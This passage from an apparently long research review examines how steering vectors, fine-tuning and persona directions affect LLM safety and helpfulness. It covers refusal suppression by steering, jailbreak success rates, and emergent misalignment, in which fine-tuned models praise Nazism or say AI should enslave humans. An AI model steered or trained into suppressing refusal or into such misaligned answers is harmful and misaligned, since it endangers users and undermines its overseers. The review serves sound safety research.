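| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction from the steering vectors brought safety back to about the unsteered level or better, and safety also improved against the new attacks. GPT-4o rated how strongly responses showed the intended behaviour. Averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, the cleaned vectors kept 105% of the original effect in the smaller Qwen model, 88% in the larger one and 113% in Llama. For steering towards the behaviours, as in the table, they kept only about 75% in the larger Qwen model. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions changed little.

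The method also worked on a vector for conciseness, whose purpose is unrelated to refusal. In the smaller Qwen model, the original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 percentage points. The cleaned vector lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened responses just as much.

Safety was harder to separate from willingness to answer. In Llama, the original self-awareness vector reduced false refusals on XSTest by 4.4 points, but the cleaned vector reduced them by only 0.2. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits on Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model showed much less of the intended behaviour. They describe the loss of safety as separable but "tightly entangled" with the intended effect and with appropriate refusals.

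Varying the limit ε_e shows how far attack success can fall with little loss in the behaviour score. In the larger Qwen model, the original power-seeking vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 10. With the strictest limit, attack success fell by 12.6 points relative to the original vector, and the behaviour score fell by only 0.12. Loosening the limit reduced attack success by another 1.3 points but lowered the behaviour score by a further 0.87. One would expect this if the original vector lay well below the trade-off curve and the cleaned one lay close to it.

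### What removing one direction can establish

After removing r, the published algorithm also stretches the vector back to its original length, so (3, 0) becomes (5, 0) and the intended effect grows from 3 to 5. This could explain why some cleaned vectors had more than 100% of the original effect. Li and Kasneci suggest instead that the two parts of the original vector partly counteracted each other.

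With this step, removing a single direction can turn v into any vector of the same length that points less than 90 degrees away from it. In the example, removing r = (0.32, 0.95) leaves (1.5, −0.5), and stretching that gives about (4.7, −1.6). The second coordinate is now negative, so the new vector increases safety. Something similar may have happened in the Qwen models, where attacks succeeded less often than with no steering. Minimizing L_safety also favors this outcome, because L_safety keeps falling when refusals become more likely than in the unsteered model.

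The method can therefore do more than delete a harmful part. For the same reason, the experiments that removed two, four or eight directions can't show how many dimensions the loss of safety occupies. Removing more directions doesn't make more vectors available, so differences between those runs must come from the search.

The experiment still shows that the models can have most of the intended behaviour without the loss of safety, but not that the removed part caused the loss. To test that, one would add the removed part alone, (0, 4) in the first example, and check that safety falls while the behaviour stays the same.

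The parts removed from different vectors were related but not identical, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of the three learned directions from a new vector, for sycophancy, reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate below the unsteered level. So some of the loss of safety seems to be common to different behaviours, even though each behaviour can be steered without it.

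### Truthfulness and refusal in the same attention heads

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about truthfulness and safety in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They trained a small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on false answers, used it to get a direction for false statements, and then steered against that direction.

| Steering strength | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers on AdvBench |
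|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

To find the cause, they examined attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. They disabled one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer fell:

score = fall for the incorrect answer − fall for the correct answer

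A head with a positive score supports the false answer. The same method, applied to refusals and harmful responses, identified heads that support refusal. Many heads supported both false answers and refusal, and steering towards truthfulness weakened them. Intervening on 20 of these heads made harmful answers much more common.

This confirms that the heads matter for refusal. Showing that they cause the trade-off would also require measuring truthfulness after the same intervention and repeating the intervention on 20 other heads. A head also outputs a vector, so, like a neuron, it can contribute to two behaviours in different ways.

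Mahmoud and colleagues relied on that possibility to protect refusal during later training. They broke the shared heads' output into features with a sparse autoencoder, discarded those that also tracked false answers, and used the rest to define a subspace for refusal. They then removed the part of each gradient that lay in this subspace, much as Sun and colleagues did with the directions for ability.

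They then trained the model on commonsense questions. Its average accuracy on seven language and reasoning tests had been 67.2% at the start.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsafe answers on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LoRA) | 76.4% | 2.9% |
| With refusal protected | 75.1% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary, 10% harmful examples | 75.4% | 55.2% |
| With refusal protected, 10% harmful examples | 73.6% | 4.0% |

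Protecting refusal lowered accuracy by less than two points and prevented most of the damage. The protected model was also slightly more truthful, answering 36.5% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.2% for the ordinary model. However, the protected training used 200 harmful prompts that the ordinary training didn't. Removing a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the benefit came specifically from the refusal features.

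### Separate all along, or pulled apart?

If two behaviours can be disentangled, they may always have had separate mechanisms, or training may have separated them. The steering experiment is better evidence that the mechanisms were already separate. Li and Kasneci didn't change the weights, so whatever lets the model show the intended behaviour without the loss of safety was already in the network. The truthfulness experiment did change the weights, so the constraint may have preserved an existing separation or led training to create a new route to the right answers that bypassed refusal.

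Patching could help decide between these explanations. Before any training, an experimenter would change the refusal features alone, then the features for false statements alone, and score both behaviours each time. If each set affected only its own behaviour, the two were already separate inside the shared heads. If either set affected both behaviours before the protected training but not after it, the training separated them.

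Some split exists for almost any pair of effects, as we saw from the arithmetic of gradients. The split in the steering experiment is informative because it reduced the intended behaviour only slightly and held under attacks that the search had not used. But this result is for particular vectors, and it does not show that every way of making a model more corrigible or more concise would leave safety unchanged.

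### Splitting a joint gain

No published study appears to have run this test on a joint gain. *OrthAlign* (2025) comes closest. It trains a model for one preference, such as safety, and then restricts training for the next to directions orthogonal to those that mattered most for the first. This method imposes the separation during training, whereas the test would start with an intervention that had already raised both scores and check whether the two gains can be separated.

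The version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with HARC is a good candidate for testing whether the two gains share a mechanism, because it became much safer and also refused fewer benign requests. An experimenter would average the difference between its activations and the original model's, add the result to the original model's activations as a steering vector, and check whether both gains reappear. They would then search for a direction whose removal eliminates the harmlessness gain, with a limit on how much helpfulness may change, and repeat the search for a direction that removes the helpfulness gain, with the same kind of limit on harmlessness.

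Because the method searches for a direction to remove, it can appear to separate two gains that have the same cause. Suppose helpfulness depends on a and harmlessness on a + b, and the steering vector changes (a, b) by (3, 0). Both scores rise by 3, entirely because of a. Removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which raises helpfulness by 1.5 and leaves harmlessness unchanged. The gains now look separable, though half the helpfulness gain is lost, but the removal has only introduced a decrease in b that cancels the harmlessness gain from a.

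Testing the removed part, (1.5, 1.5), reveals the mistake, because that part still raises helpfulness by 1.5 and harmlessness by 3. If the two gains had come from separate coordinates, as in (3, 4), the parts would be (3, 0) and (0, 4), and each would raise only one score.

The experimenter also needs to know how easily the method separates things that belong together. One control would be to try to separate helpfulness on cooking questions from helpfulness on gardening questions. If the search separates those just as easily, then separating helpfulness from harmlessness is little evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms.

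The available examples may limit any such search. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy and found that hardly any of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic. When an attempt to separate two traits fails on data like that, the cause may be the examples rather than the model. To study a joint gain in helpfulness and harmlessness, the search would need both helpful but unsafe responses and safe but unhelpful ones, on the same kinds of request.

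## The assistant persona as a possible common cause

The steering vectors above mostly targeted single behaviours. A broader possible common cause is the persona, the character in whose voice a model writes. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, from doctors to internet trolls. Later training makes one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. If the model represents which character is speaking, that representation could affect both how useful and how harmful its answers are. Training that moved the model towards a competent, well-meaning adviser would then raise both helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

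### Emergent misalignment

The main reason to take this idea seriously is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said AI should enslave humans.

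New coding habits alone wouldn't explain this. A simpler explanation is that the training changed something that many kinds of answer depend on. In a control that supports this explanation, the users in the training examples explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching, and training on the same code did not cause similar misconduct. The misconduct seems to have depended on what the code implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

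The control does not work in every model. Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the educational examples did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Replacing the bad completions with good ones is a more dependable control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for nearly all its datasets and found little misalignment, except in one Ministral model trained on secure code.

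Emergent misalignment looks like the reverse of a joint gain, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling together. One fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look for expired medicine that might make them feel woozy. That answer is both harmful and useless, so a model playing a malicious character would score lower on both measures. But the headline figures count only misaligned answers, and nobody rated how helpful the other answers were.

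In these experiments, the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Two parts of harmlessness, refusing harmful requests and not volunteering harm, must therefore depend on partly different things, and a persona could control whether a model volunteers harm without controlling whether it refuses harmful requests.

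### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the upstream variable. They compared the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

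The strongest of these features, the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

This is good evidence that the feature influences harm, but the ten features did not all have the same effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Accuracy is a large part of helpfulness, so the feature with the most control over harm may have little effect on much of what makes an answer useful. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment and incoherence but not helpfulness.

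Honesty and misalignment also partly separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4%, far above its original level, but only reduced misaligned answers to 24.2%. If one variable controlled both, raising honesty that far should also have removed the misalignment.

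### Persona vectors

To find a persona vector, Anthropic researchers prompt a model to show a named trait, such as sycophancy, and then its opposite, and take the difference in mean activations. They can subtract this vector from the model's activations while it runs. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

Adding a bad trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the training data reward a trait level of 3. If the experimenter adds 3, the weights need to contribute nothing, and the trait disappears when the experimenter stops adding it. If the experimenter instead subtracts 3, the weights have to contribute 6 to reach 3.

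Drake and Eberstadt (2026) saw something like the second case in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice made about 24% of its answers misaligned. Steering the model away from a misalignment direction during that training raised the figure to about 50%. Steering with random directions left it at or below the baseline, so the misalignment direction clearly mattered.

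Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that earlier tests of preventative steering had checked general ability but not safety. They ran three safety benchmarks along with MMLU. When they trained models on hallucinated answers while adding the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination score fell much less and stayed above 70% in both models.

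So a vector named after one trait had more effect on another. Some of that effect may come from restoring refusal, which the hallucination data seem to have weakened before any steering. The sycophancy vector caused only small changes, and their direction varied by benchmark. In Llama, one measure of harm rose from 8.2% to 11.9% while another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

MMLU scores hardly changed within each series of runs, so the hallucination result is a gain in harmlessness with knowledge preserved rather than a joint gain. Tang and colleagues also did not test random directions, so other vectors of the same size might have had similar effects.

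### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of traits. They instructed three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles varied most along a line from fantastical figures to professionals such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant sat close to the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as

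v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles)

The best evidence for a common cause comes from steering pretrained models that have had no assistant training along this axis. The steered models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, and when prompted to describe themselves, they more often used words like "friendly" and "helpful". Human writing already links competence with goodwill in such characters, and assistant training may strengthen both by drawing on that link. Persona vectors can also form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted some from early checkpoints of Apertus-8B that could still steer the finished assistant, although the early vectors for evil had almost no effect.

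Persona certainly affects harm. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. Prompts that assigned them a suitable persona raised this to between 65.3% and 88.5%. To counter such prompts, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which stops the component along the axis from falling below a floor τ:

x′ = x − min(v · x − τ, 0) v

Here v has length one. If τ is 3, a component of 1 along v is raised to 3, and a component of 5 stays the same. Capping activations at several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

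This experiment measured harm and ability under the same intervention, which most persona studies don't do. But none of the four tests measures over-refusal or users' preferences, and a model can solve as many mathematics problems as before while refusing ordinary requests more often. The researchers also picked the layers and the floor that gave the best combination of safety and ability. Some settings slightly raised some ability scores, but a few small rises are unsurprising among so many settings.

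The axis also measures distance from the default assistant rather than harmfulness. In one test, a model first played a role and then received a harmful question. Its position on the axis during the role correlated with how often it answered harmfully (r = 0.39 to 0.52), which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

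A preference for harmlessness may not be limited to the assistant character. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that post-training also shifts a model's predictions of what the *user* will write towards harmless tasks. Holding the assistant's persona fixed might miss that part of the change.

### Which comes first, persona or refusal?

If persona is a common cause, it should affect both refusal and the quality of answers. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether it affects refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, one telling the model to share everything it knew and the other telling it to be evasive. They added the direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests, and then tried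 to restore refusal.

| Intervention | Refused, Llama | Neither refused nor harmful, Llama | Refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
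| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the models compute a refusal signal in earlier layers and that persona determines in late layers whether they express it. On this view, a model steered towards compliance still computes the refusal signal but doesn't refuse.

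The order of the layers is less certain than this suggests, because the persona vector was always added at layer 20. Removing it at layer 18 could have no effect, since it had not yet been added. Removing it at layer 20 cancelled the addition immediately, so refusal was almost bound to return to normal. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because two layers had already processed the vector and removing a random direction instead did not help. Adding the vector at layer 10 or 15 would show whether the apparent gate stays in the late layers or moves with the layer where the vector is added.

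The direction also partly captures refusal as well as a persona, because one of the instructions on the evasive side was "Refuse to share any substantive information" and another told the model always to "deflect, redirect, or refuse". The cosine between the two directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, but that does not rule out linked effects. The compliant persona was also nearly at right angles to the assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, so these two studies were not manipulating the same variable.

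The steering may also have been too strong. More than half of Llama's responses to harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such output as typically incoherent or off-topic. This suggests that the steering impaired Llama's general ability to give sensible answers as well as its caution.

The study's only test of helpfulness is a set of 50 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. The models answered all of them coherently before steering and in every steered condition tested, so the score could not improve. The experiment therefore shows that adding a persona vector can suppress refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on the persona direction or that moving along it improves both scores.

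### Keeping the persona out of training

Two studies come closer to the question of joint gains, because they test whether the effects of *training* pass through a persona.

To isolate the persona, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, the resulting four-dimensional subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance, and most of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

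Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the persona to the original model made as many as 45.4% of answers misaligned.

However, the model trained without the persona subspace also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the bad advice it had been trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may have prevented the model from learning the behaviour at all, or removed its ability to portray a bad character. If so, the model had learned little that could spread to other behaviour.

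Drake and Eberstadt kept more of the narrow behaviour by removing a single misalignment direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and it still wrote insecure code almost as often (8.0% against 10.4%). Orgad and colleagues similarly reduced broad misalignment by pruning a few weights before fine-tuning, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

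Removing the persona after training had weaker effects. It eliminated 36% of the misalignment in Nadaf's model. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. The persona accounts for a substantial part of the harm in these models, but other mechanisms also contribute.

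Drake and Eberstadt built a separate persona vector with Anthropic's procedure. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned made 11.5% of answers misaligned, but removing it from the bad-medical model did not reduce misalignment. Adding a vector can thus cause misalignment even if the misalignment that training produces doesn't depend on it.

There is also no single misalignment persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the directions in which activations vary most anyway, the cosines between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters. If so, some of the broad misconduct comes from general damage rather than a switch to a worse character.

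### The result that would confirm a common cause

A convincing test would start with a model that training had made both more helpful and less harmful. Researchers would first define the persona direction or subspace using only the original model. They would then run the trained model with its activations along that subspace held at their original values, and score its responses again. If the persona were the common cause, both gains would disappear (a mediated share close to 1 for each), while the model's other improvements would remain. Holding random directions at their original values would leave both gains in place.

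The random directions need to match the persona in how much of the model's activity they carry, as well as in number. A typical random direction carries very little, so removing it may do nothing for that reason alone. Nadaf matched only the number of dimensions, and acknowledges this. The experimenter also has to restore the persona's old value instead of projecting it out, as Nadaf did.

Nobody appears to have reported this result. The two training studies tracked increases in harm, so there was no helpfulness gain to explain. The coherence score in Nadaf's study rose from 85.9 to 96.3 when the persona was absent during training, but a coherent answer can still be unhelpful.

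The helpfulness half of the test should measure willingness to help separately from skill. A malicious character can still be a competent programmer, so persona may affect a model's willingness to help more than its skill. Researchers could score the new model on open-ended advice and on problems with checkable answers. If holding the persona fixed removed the gains in harmlessness and advice but not the gain on checkable problems, persona would be a common cause of the first two gains, and the third would have a different cause.
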